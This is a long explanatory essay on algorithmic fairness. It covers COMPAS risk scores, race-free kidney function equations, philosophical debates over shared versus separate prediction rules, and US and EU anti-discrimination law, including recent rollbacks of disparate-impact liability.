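The recorded rates of new charges were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Predicting a new charge for every Black defendant and none for any white defendant would be correct for 51% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants. COMPAS was more accurate than this by about 12 points for Black defendants and 6 for white defendants. So the score adds more information for Black defendants, even though it is less accurate for them.

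Among Black defendants, 63% of those with a high score faced a new charge, against 35% of those with a low score. Among white defendants, the figures were 59% and 29%. So the groups differ in degree, unlike in the mirror-image case. Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible classifier with seven features, and it was no more accurate than the two-feature rule. That suggests the main limit on accuracy is information missing from the records. But they did not train separate rules for Black and white defendants, so their results do not show how much that would help.

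The recorded outcome is a new charge, not a new crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same behaviour leads to more charges there. This raises the residents' recorded base rate and gives them more previous convictions, which the formula counts against them. Some false positives may be people who committed a crime that nobody noticed, and some true positives may be innocent. Nobody can tell from these records how much of the difference in base rates comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

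ProPublica's data also included too many people who reoffended. Matias Barenstein, an economist, found in 2019 that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit incorrectly. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45% to 36%, and so also lowers the share of people with high scores who went on to face a new charge.

### Estimating kidney function

Kidney function offers a better check, because doctors can measure it directly. The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. A persistent rate below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR takes hours, because doctors have to inject a substance and track how quickly the kidneys remove it. They usually estimate it instead from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

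The standard equation from 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. On a logarithmic scale, the equation is a weighted sum with a bend at a normal creatinine level, and multiplying by 1.159 adds a constant. The race term therefore amounted to using the same weights for everyone but a different cutoff for each group. In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak.

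Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted a new equation without race and tested it on 4,050 people from 12 other studies. About 580 of them were Black. The table shows the median error, in the same units as GFR:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
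| 2009, leaving out the race term | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Simply deleting the race term would have made the estimates for Black patients much too low. The new equation splits the error almost equally between the groups, with opposite signs, much as a compromise cutoff did for the tutored and untutored loan applicants. The groups' median errors are now 7.5 units apart, up from 3.2 under the old equation.

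Researchers often report another measure, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, which gives the opposite impression. If a patient's measured GFR is 60, for example, any estimate from 42 to 78 counts as accurate. With the 2009 equation, this share was 85.1% for Black patients and 89.5% for others. With the 2021 equation, it was 87.2% and 86.5%. The gap almost disappeared, partly because the estimates became more accurate for Black patients and partly because they became less accurate for everyone else. By Cleary's rule, though, the new equation is more biased than the old one, and the bias is now against a different group.

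An estimate of kidney function that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay a referral to a specialist, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to unnecessarily reduce the dose of a drug or stop it. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation for all laboratories in the United States.

The clearest consequence so far has been delays for Black patients who needed a kidney transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR is 20 or lower. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the race term, the old equation raised it to 20.9, and the patient had to wait longer to qualify. Since January 2023, the national transplant network has required hospitals to find Black patients who were delayed this way and credit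 them with the lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 had received a credit, averaging about two years.

Observational data don't settle why creatinine differs between the groups. Muscle, diet, medicines and the way kidneys handle creatinine could all play a part, and race is at best a rough stand-in for them. Studies in several African countries found that the race term made estimates less accurate, which is hard to explain if the term reflected something common to all Black people. Measured kidney function also varies from day to day, so some of the apparent error in every equation is error in the measurement it is compared with.

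In both groups, higher creatinine means poorer kidney function, so this too is a difference of degree. A second blood marker, cystatin C, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues combined the two markers in an equation that does not use race. It was more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and its errors for the two groups were closer together.

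## Whether the same rule for everyone is fair treatment

The 2021 kidney equation gives the same estimate to any two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. It tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in other patients. Some people would call this equal treatment because the calculation doesn't use race, while others would call it unequal because the errors run in opposite directions for the two groups. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have defended several positions on this question. The website that judges accounts by name and age is a good test of these positions because its facts are known.

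When a tenth of the accounts belong to the minority, the website can choose between three rules. The last three columns give the number of mistakes per 10,000 accounts, of which 9,000 belong to the majority:

| Rule | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority mistakes | Minority mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled optimum | 96.6% | 47.9% | 309 | 521 | 830 |
| Minimax rule | 84.1% | 84.1% | 1,428 | 159 | 1,587 |
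| Separate rules | 98.7% | 98.7% | 114 | 13 | 127 |

### Like cases, like answers

The simplest argument for a shared rule has three premises:

1. Fairness means treating like cases alike.
2. Two people with the same features are like cases.
3. A shared rule gives two people with the same features the same answer.

If all three are true, a shared rule is fair. Hardt's essay *How big data is unfair* reports a version of this argument. A former computer expert at the Chicago police defended a crime-forecasting program by saying that it "had absolutely nothing to do with race" and consisted of equations.

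The second premise fails when a feature means different things in different groups. In the website example, an account of average age whose name is slightly more common than average has a 98% chance of being real if it belongs to the majority and a 2% chance if it belongs to the minority. Two accounts with the same recorded features can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to be real, which is all the website cares about.

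The first premise is also less helpful than it seems, because both sides in the dispute over COMPAS, the court risk score, could appeal to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. One side wanted people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend, and the other wanted people who behave in the same way to be equally likely to get a low score.

A defender of the shared rule can answer that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences. The encyclopedia gives Frederick Schauer's example of airport security, which screens everyone's bags although some passengers are much more likely than others to carry something forbidden. But a scanner works equally well on every bag, whereas the website's shared rule is adjusted to one group and works less well for the other.

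Another defence of the shared rule is that separate rules judge people by their group and so fail to treat them as individuals. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, sets out this objection and the usual reply, that every prediction generalises. An employer who relies on a test turns away some low scorers who would have done the job well, because other low scorers did it badly. If generalising were wrong, the shared rule would be wrong too. On the view Binns describes, a rule should be judged by which people it misjudges, and how many, compared with the cost of making it more accurate. By that standard the website should use separate rules, which make 127 mistakes instead of 830.

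Some philosophers, such as Benjamin Eidelson, take a middle position. Eidelson allows generalisations about race or sex if the decision maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart from the group. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that a formula can leave out a person's group at all. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in a given society, then a formula that rewards a mathematics degree already takes sex into account.

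### Four standards for a fair test

Psychologists argued about the same question in the 1970s. Under Cleary's standard, a test is fair if the shared formula predicts neither too high nor too low for any group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this standard was too simple because it ignored how colleges and employers use the test. Others soon proposed their own standards.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college, and a test sorts them into high and low scorers. In both groups, 60% of the high scorers would succeed at the college and 20% of the low scorers would. Group A has 50 high scorers, and group B has 20. So 40 people in A and 28 in B would succeed. The college admits all the high scorers and nobody else.

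| Standard | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Places for B that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Success rate at each score | 60% and 20% | 60% and 20% | 20 |
| Einhorn and Bass | Success rate among those admitted | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| Thorndike | People admitted for each one who would succeed | 1.25 | 0.71 | 35 |
| Darlington, Cole | Chance of admission for those who would succeed | 75% | 43% | 65 |

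The last column assumes that A keeps its 50 places and that the extra places in B go to randomly chosen low scorers.

In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole compared six models of fair selection and preferred the last one, because it gives the same opportunity to everyone who could succeed. Hardt and colleagues proposed the same condition in 2016 and called it equal opportunity. To meet it in this example, the college would admit 65 people from B, but 44 of them would fail, and admission may not be good for those 44.

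Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict except in special cases (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). Thorndike's standard also gives different results for admissions and rejections, according to Cahan and Gamliel (2006) in *Definition and measurement of selection bias*. The college rejects 50 people from A, where 60 would fail. In B, 72 would fail, so to keep the same ratio of rejections to people who would fail, it would have to reject 60 and admit 40. Applying the standard to admissions instead gives B 35 places. According to a report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, minority samples are usually so small that a fair test can look unfair by chance.

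In this example the test means the same thing in both groups, so they need the same rule. The standards still conflict because they differ on who should bear the burden of an imperfect test. Cleary's standard protects the college from wrong predictions, while Cole's protects able applicants whom the test misses. Among applicants who would succeed, a larger share have low scores in group B (16 of 28) than in group A (10 of 40). The philosopher David Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for a similar problem, in which people from disadvantaged groups who are good risks often lack the features that would show it.

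### One group bears more of the mistakes

Hardt's college, which tosses a coin for minority applicants and reads everyone else's files, is the standard example for the view that unequal accuracy is itself wrong. A mistake burdens the person it concerns, so a rule is unfair to the members of a group if it is much more likely to misjudge them and nobody can give them a good reason for it. The website's pooled optimum is 47.9% accurate for the minority, slightly worse than a coin toss.

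A formula that many institutions share can also do harm that coin tosses can't. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary mistake becomes a moral problem when it shuts a person out of an opportunity everywhere. If ten lenders each tossed a coin for each applicant, nearly every applicant would get a loan from someone, but if all ten used the same formula, they would refuse the same people.

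On one view, held by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, a rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify a decision have unequal prospects under it. Under the pooled optimum, the owner of a real account has a 96.6% chance of keeping it if they are in the majority and a 47.9% chance if they are in the minority, so the rule is unfair by this definition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) start from the idea that a decision maker should care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence of unfairness. Hellman uses a similar ratio. It would expose a court that preferred jailing ten innocent people to freeing one dangerous person, but only when the defendants were Black. Hellman calls the ratio only a sign of unfairness, since it also depends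 on base rates.

The ratio does not detect the problem with the website's rule. The pooled optimum blocks 3.4% of real majority accounts and lets through 3.4% of fake ones, and for the minority both figures are 52.1%, so the ratio is one to one in each group. Comparing the ratios can show that someone weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different people, but not that a rule is useless for one of the groups.

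How bad a mistake is also depends on its consequences. A false alarm does serious harm if it sends someone to prison, but may benefit them if it leads to an offer of extra help. Robert Long therefore argues that each group should have its own cutoff if the same mistake harms one group more than another.

### People, coins and rooms

The best-known argument against treating an accuracy gap as a wrong comes from Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hedden imagines that each person randomly gets a coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each coin will land, and the best method is to predict the likelier side according to its label.

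In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of landing heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as these chances indicate, half the people in each room get heads. But predicting the more likely side of each coin gives the wrong answer for 4 of the 20 people in room A and 8 of the 20 in room B. No method could do better, and nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to predict.

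Hedden checks eleven statistical criteria of fairness, including equal accuracy and equal error rates. The coin predictions violate all of them except calibration within groups. Hedden accepts that one as probably necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. A gap between groups can still be a sign that something is wrong, but it isn't wrong in itself.

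Corbett-Davies and Goel had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think a fair rule treats borderline cases the same way, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates also depend on people far from the border, so they can differ between groups even when the rule treats borderline cases identically. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they interpret the proofs that fairness measures conflict as results about flawed measures, which don't settle whether a fair rule is possible. In the abstract for *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel recommends treating similarly risky people similarly.

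Critics reply that real groups differ from rooms. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different types of prediction need different standards. A coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the ten criteria are not necessary for every system, but some may be necessary for widely used ones.

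Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, accept Hedden's verdict on the coins, but they think it has little bearing on societies with a history of injustice. They argue that a model is just only if nobody can improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. The coin predictions pass this test, but exam-monitoring software fails it when it works badly on dark skin because camera makers treated light skin as normal.

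Hedden's coin argument does not apply to the website, because the minority's lower accuracy is avoidable. No rule would be more accurate for Room B, but a separate rule for the website's minority would be as accurate as the majority's. The best single rule for the pooled data also fails the one fairness criterion that the coin example did not rule out. A minority account has a roughly even chance of being real whatever its score, so a high score is strong evidence that a majority account is real but almost no evidence that a minority account is. Someone who accepts every step of Hedden's argument should therefore still reject the pooled rule.

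In a footnote, Hedden discusses a case of this kind in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A calibrated score has to take into account which room a person is in. If calibration and blindness to group can't both be requirements of fairness, Hedden would give up the blindness requirement.

Calibration also has critics. Hu (2025) argues that it can't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because everyone belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for some of them, such as Black and white people or men and women, won't be calibrated for all of them unless its predictions are perfect. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* objects that nobody thinks a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and that algorithms shouldn't face a different standard.

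Calibration is also easy to satisfy in the website's case. A score based only on account age is calibrated in both groups, but it ignores the information in names and leads to 1,587 mistakes.

### The best available rule for each group

Doctors are supposed to do their best for each patient and to do no harm. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) apply these principles to groups. They accept separate rules on two conditions. Each group's rule must be at least as accurate for that group as the shared rule, which is their version of doing no harm. It must also be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's rule. This second condition comes from economics, where a division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Wang and colleagues start from the same medical principles.

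Ustun and colleagues illustrate the argument with two groups of about 600 people. With a separate rule for each group, the error rate is 33% in both. Because group A has four more people than group B, the shared rule with the fewest errors is the best possible rule for A and the worst possible for B, where its error rate is 67%. Requiring equal accuracy closes the gap but gives both groups a 50% error rate, so looking only at the gap would miss that both do worse than with separate rules.

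On the website, separate rules meet both conditions. They are more accurate than the pooled optimum for both the majority (98.7% against 96.6%) and the minority. Each group's rule would be only 9% accurate for the other, so hardly anyone would have a reason to lie about their group.

Separate rules would still require the website to ask about group membership and act on it, as Hardt objects. The conditions give most members of a group a reason to answer truthfully, but they protect the group and not each member. Some of the 127 people whom the separate rules misjudge would have done better under another rule. Dwork and colleagues add that someone could use separate rules to discriminate by choosing the training goal for that purpose.

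It can also be unclear which groups should have their own rules. For people who belong to several groups, Ustun and colleagues offer a procedure that splits the population by one characteristic at a time. It discards any split that, on held-back data, leaves some group preferring the shared rule or another group's rule. The result might be one rule for young men, one for older men and one for all women. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who belongs to two overlapping groups could choose either group's rule. Neither idea helps with people whose group is disputed.

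The most serious practical objection is small samples, since a separate rule trained on few cases can serve its group worse than the shared rule. Ustun and colleagues give a number of cases per group that is enough to guarantee both conditions:

(64 × log(number of candidate rules) + 4 × log(2 × (number of groups)² / δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and ε is how much better, on the training data, each group's own rule is than the alternatives. With 1,000 candidate rules, two groups, a δ of 5% and an ε of 10 points, it comes to about 46,000 people from each group. Fewer will often do, which is why their procedure tests each split.

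Whether a rule does harm also depends on the rule it replaces. Suppose the website may use only shared rules and starts from the pooled optimum, the shared rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall. Any other shared rule that is more accurate for the minority must be less accurate for the majority, or it would make fewer mistakes than the pooled optimum. A strict ban on harm would therefore keep the minority's accuracy at 47.9%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes requiring equality while making no group worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but on the website it also rules out the minimax rule.

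### Helping the worst-served group

If some people must lose, one answer is to choose the rule under which the worst-served group does best, which philosophers call maximin. Compared with the pooled optimum, the minimax rule makes 362 fewer mistakes on the minority and 1,119 more on the majority, so about three people lose for each one who gains. A supporter of maximin would accept this, because each member of the minority faces a far higher risk of a mistake under the pooled optimum.

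Prioritarianism and sufficientarianism are milder than the minimax rule. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else. If the website counted each mistake about a minority account 2.25 times, it would choose a line that is 93.7% accurate for the majority and 65.2% for the minority. It would choose the minimax line only if it counted each one nine times. A sufficientarian wants everybody to have enough. If enough meant 60% accuracy, the best shared line would be 94.8% accurate for the majority and 60% for the minority. That line is 12 points more accurate for the minority than the pooled optimum, but it makes about 40 more mistakes per 10,000 accounts.

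*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the fullest case against levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that researchers measure fairness only as the gap between groups, which makes equality the only goal. They call this habit "strict egalitarianism by default". They give four reasons to reject levelling down. It harms people for no purpose where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in cancer detection. It shows a lack of equal concern and can stigmatise the group it is meant to help. It wastes the chance to improve anybody's situation, which is the aim of equality law. And it conflicts with many theories of just distribution, including less strict theories related to maximin. They recommend setting a minimum rate the system must reach for every group.

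This objection doesn't apply to the minimax rule when the website may use only shared rules, because the majority's loss then makes the minority's gain possible. It applies once separate rules are available, because keeping the minimax rule would then lower both groups' accuracy by 14.6 points and benefit neither.

The group a classifier serves worst may not be the worst-off in society. If the people with unusual names were aristocrats, maximin would still favour them, but Lazar and Stone's principle would not, because it requires sacrifices only for disadvantaged groups.

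### When the records are biased

Every accuracy-based position so far assumes that the recorded outcomes are true. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse what happens when those records are wrong.

Suppose an employer has records of 600 people from group B, half of whom look qualified on the available features. Of those 300, 200 did the job well, as did 100 of the other 300. The best rule accepts the people who look qualified and is correct for 400 of the 600. But biased supervisors recorded 40% of the successes in each half as failures, so the records show 120 successes among the 300 who look qualified and 60 among the rest. A rule that refuses everyone matches 70% of these records, while the best rule matches only 60%. Training on the records therefore produces the rule that refuses everyone, although that rule is correct for only half the group.

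A separate rule for group B, trained only on records distorted by supervisors' prejudice, reproduces that prejudice in full. If the same features indicate success in both groups, a shared rule trained mostly on accurate records from group A would treat B better.

Requiring equal opportunity can correct for the biased records. Suppose A has 600 people like those in B, but with accurate records. The best rule accepts two thirds of the recorded successes in each group, so it meets the requirement even on the biased records. Refusing everyone in B would meet it only if the employer also refused everyone in A, which would make more errors on those records (480 against 440). Training with the requirement therefore produces the best rule, as long as B makes up less than five eighths of the people. Fairness requirements usually lower measured accuracy, but here the requirement raises true accuracy.

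Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, truly equal base rates, and mistakes in the records that don't depend on a person's features. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) shows that the conditions on group size and bias are necessary as well as sufficient in this model, and extends the result to other kinds of data and rules. If the base rates really differ, the same requirement can push training away from the best rule, and an employer can't tell from the records alone whether they differ.

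Accurate records can raise a moral problem too. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from past crime data, and the other responds to crimes that evenly spaced cameras have just recorded. The forecasts seem less fair, even if the police set a stricter threshold for acting on them so that both systems have the same false positive rate. On their account, this is because past crime locations predict future ones largely as a result of segregation and poverty, while a camera would show an offender in any society. They conclude that people should be more cautious about using evidence to punish if it would not be informative in a similar world without the injustice.

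In lending, a person's address might fail this test in a city with a history of segregation, while a broken promise to the same bank might pass. The answer depends on what a just city would look like, which people also dispute. The test can apply to a separate rule for each group as well as to a shared one, since even the most accurate rule for a group may rely on evidence that fails it.

### What each position recommends

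The website's case is favourable to separate rules, because it supposes that the website knows each account's group, has plenty of data and can trust its records. The verdicts are then as follows:

| Position | Pooled optimum | Minimax rule | Separate rules | Choice if separate rules are not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, same answer | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Pooled optimum, which makes fewer mistakes |
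| Correct on average for each group (Cleary) | Fair | Fair | Fair | No preference |
| Equal error ratio | Fair | Fair | Fair | No preference |
| Equal error rates | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Minimax rule |
| Calibration within groups | Unfair | Fair, if the score uses age alone | Fair | Minimax rule |
| Best rule for each group, without harm | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Pooled optimum, if that is the starting point |
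| Worst-served group first | Worst | Better | Best | Minimax rule |

The pooled optimum meets Cleary's standard because its errors for the minority cancel out. It overrates minority accounts with common names and underrates those with rare ones, but its average prediction, that half are real, is correct.

Only the first position objects to separate rules. Its supporters have to tell both groups that treating identical files identically justifies 508 extra mistakes per 1,000 minority accounts and 195 per 9,000 majority accounts. That is hard to defend for user names, but it may be easier where people have good reason to fear what an institution will do with a record of their race or religion.

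If the website can't use separate rules, the minimax rule best fits the positions based on equal error rates, calibration and concern for the worst-served group, while the pooled optimum best fits those based on making the fewest mistakes and banning harm. Lazar and Stone's principle could support either rule, depending on whether making three mistakes for every one avoided is disproportionate.

Someone who sees merit in several positions could give each some weight. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) discusses a procedure that gives every measure equal consideration and that the decision maker commits to before anyone knows the results. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve object to such procedures because two options can look equally good in advance although only one risks a very unfair outcome. The paper replies that the objection matters when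 the numbers represent people's well-being, but not when each represents an imaginary judge who cares about a single measure. This reply is less convincing for a measure such as the minority's accuracy, because real people lose their accounts when that accuracy is low.

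## What the law says about shared and separate rules

On the website that classifies accounts by name and age, separate rules made the fewest mistakes about both groups. If an American employer used separate rules for different races, that would almost certainly be illegal.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. A shared rule ignores group membership, so it isn't disparate treatment unless somebody chose it to harm a group, but it can still have a disparate impact.

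### How a neutral test can be illegal

The idea of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibited the requirements. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

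The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes three steps in a disparate-impact claim. Suppose an employer uses the test from the college example, which passes 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. A rejected applicant must first show that the test causes the difference in pass rates. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for instance because people who pass are three times as likely to do the job well. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by identifying another method that serves the employer equally well and has less disparate impact, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

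The applicant can't propose separate rules as the alternative, because they would be disparate treatment. The proposal has to be group-blind, such as an extra question that picks out able people with low scores. Fallah and colleagues cite several recent attempts to find such "less discriminatory alternatives", meaning models that are as accurate as the existing one but fairer.

### When a separate rule is legal

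The main statute in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status or age, among other things. According to Fallah and colleagues, people commonly read it as prohibiting lenders from using different models for different groups.

American lenders may use separate linear rules for different age groups, but not for different races or sexes. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a lender to have one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, each with its own weights. If a lender has a narrower scorecard for people aged 62 or over, it must make sure that their age doesn't count against them.

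In employment law, a true generalisation about a group is not a defence to a discrimination claim. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer had made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still ruled against the employer, since many women don't live as long as the average man.

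Congress went further in 1991. State employment offices had been reporting scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same reported score could have quite different raw scores. The new law banned this. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues) points out that the law prohibits different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. That rules out shared weights with group cutoffs for any employment test. The law probably rules out separate weights too, because it also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results", and scoring the same answers with a different formula does that. If an employer found that higher scores predicted better accuracy for white employees and worse for non-white employees, or the reverse, as with the toll collectors'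 aptitude test, the employer could legally drop the test but not reverse its scoring for one group.

Courts have been more flexible about separate rules for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physical differences and are equally demanding for both. Thirty push-ups don't indicate the same level of fitness in a man as in a woman, which is also the statistical argument for separate cutoffs.

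The best-known court decision on an algorithm is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge saw a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis objected, among other things, that the score took sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. Men reoffend more often than women with similar records, so a tool that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. The court concluded that the tool included sex for accuracy, not to discriminate.

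The decision settles little beyond that case. Loomis argued that the score violated due process, the right to a fair procedure, but didn't claim that it violated equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by the government. He also didn't show that the judge relied on sex. The court required warnings on future reports, including one about studies suggesting that such scores may overrate the risk of minority offenders. Courts are also much stricter about race, so a court that accepts sex as an input for the sake of accuracy could easily reject race.

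### Equal selection rates and unequal accuracy

Disparate impact depends mainly on how often each group gets the favourable answer. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's (the 80% rule). If the rates are close enough, the guidelines don't require the employer to study whether the test predicts anything.

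An employer can therefore pass this check with a test that is very inaccurate for one group. Suppose half of the applicants in each group could do the job, and the test works like the website's pooled optimum. It passes half of each group, so the ratio of the pass rates is 100%, even though 96.6% of the majority applicants who pass can do the job, compared with 47.9% of the minority applicants who pass.

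A perfect test can also fail the check. If 40 of 100 people in one group and 28 of 100 in another could do the job, a test that made no mistakes would pass exactly those people. The ratio of the pass rates would be 70%, so the employer would have to justify the test. That should be easy, but the employer with the useless test wouldn't have to justify it at all.

A court challenge to the inaccurate test may be possible because the Supreme Court has held that the comparison should involve people who are qualified for the job. Among applicants who could do the job, the test passes 96.6% of the majority and 47.9% of the minority, a ratio of about 50%. Counting only qualified people makes the legal standard close to equal opportunity, the condition that Hardt and colleagues proposed. Evidence is hard to get because an employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done.

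If groups pass a test at different rates, an employer should check under the guidelines, where feasible, whether a group does better on the job than its scores predict. This is close to Cleary's definition of a biased test. An employer that finds such a bias may replace the test or change how it uses the scores, so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. In 1978 that change could have been a separate cutoff for each group, but the law has not allowed this since 1991.

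### The retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that the theory violates equal treatment by requiring employers and others to rebalance outcomes by race. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift orders won on this theory.

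The effects have been greatest for organisations that receive federal money, such as colleges and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers them, but the ban on disparate impact was in agency regulations, not in the statute. The Justice Department rescinded its version in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Private individuals have been unable to sue under these regulations since 2001. If a college's admission formula has a disparate impact by race, a rejected applicant now has little recourse under Title VI without evidence of intentional discrimination.

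In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The change also bars some special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit on different terms to groups that had been shut out. These programs were one of the few legal ways for lenders to consider race. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015.

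The most detailed legal argument against disparate impact is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, on employment. It relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination.

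Under this reading, an employer needs only a rational business purpose for a test, and the law presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. The applicant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective and no more costly. Courts would almost certainly uphold a shared rule that worked well for most applicants and badly for a minority, because it has some plausible connection to the job.

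*Griggs* and the legislation that followed it strongly support the opposing view. The Court held the company liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and Congress later wrote disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about one company, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

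The opinion affects what the government enforces. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency responsible for Title VII, planned to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. But the opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains, so an employer that stops checking its tests could still lose a private lawsuit. The Supreme Court may soon settle some of this. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, with possible consequences for employment.

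### Europe

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, and accuracy isn't always a defense there either. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. But Lohaus and colleagues note that decision makers have more freedom in the EU than in the US to correct indirect discrimination.

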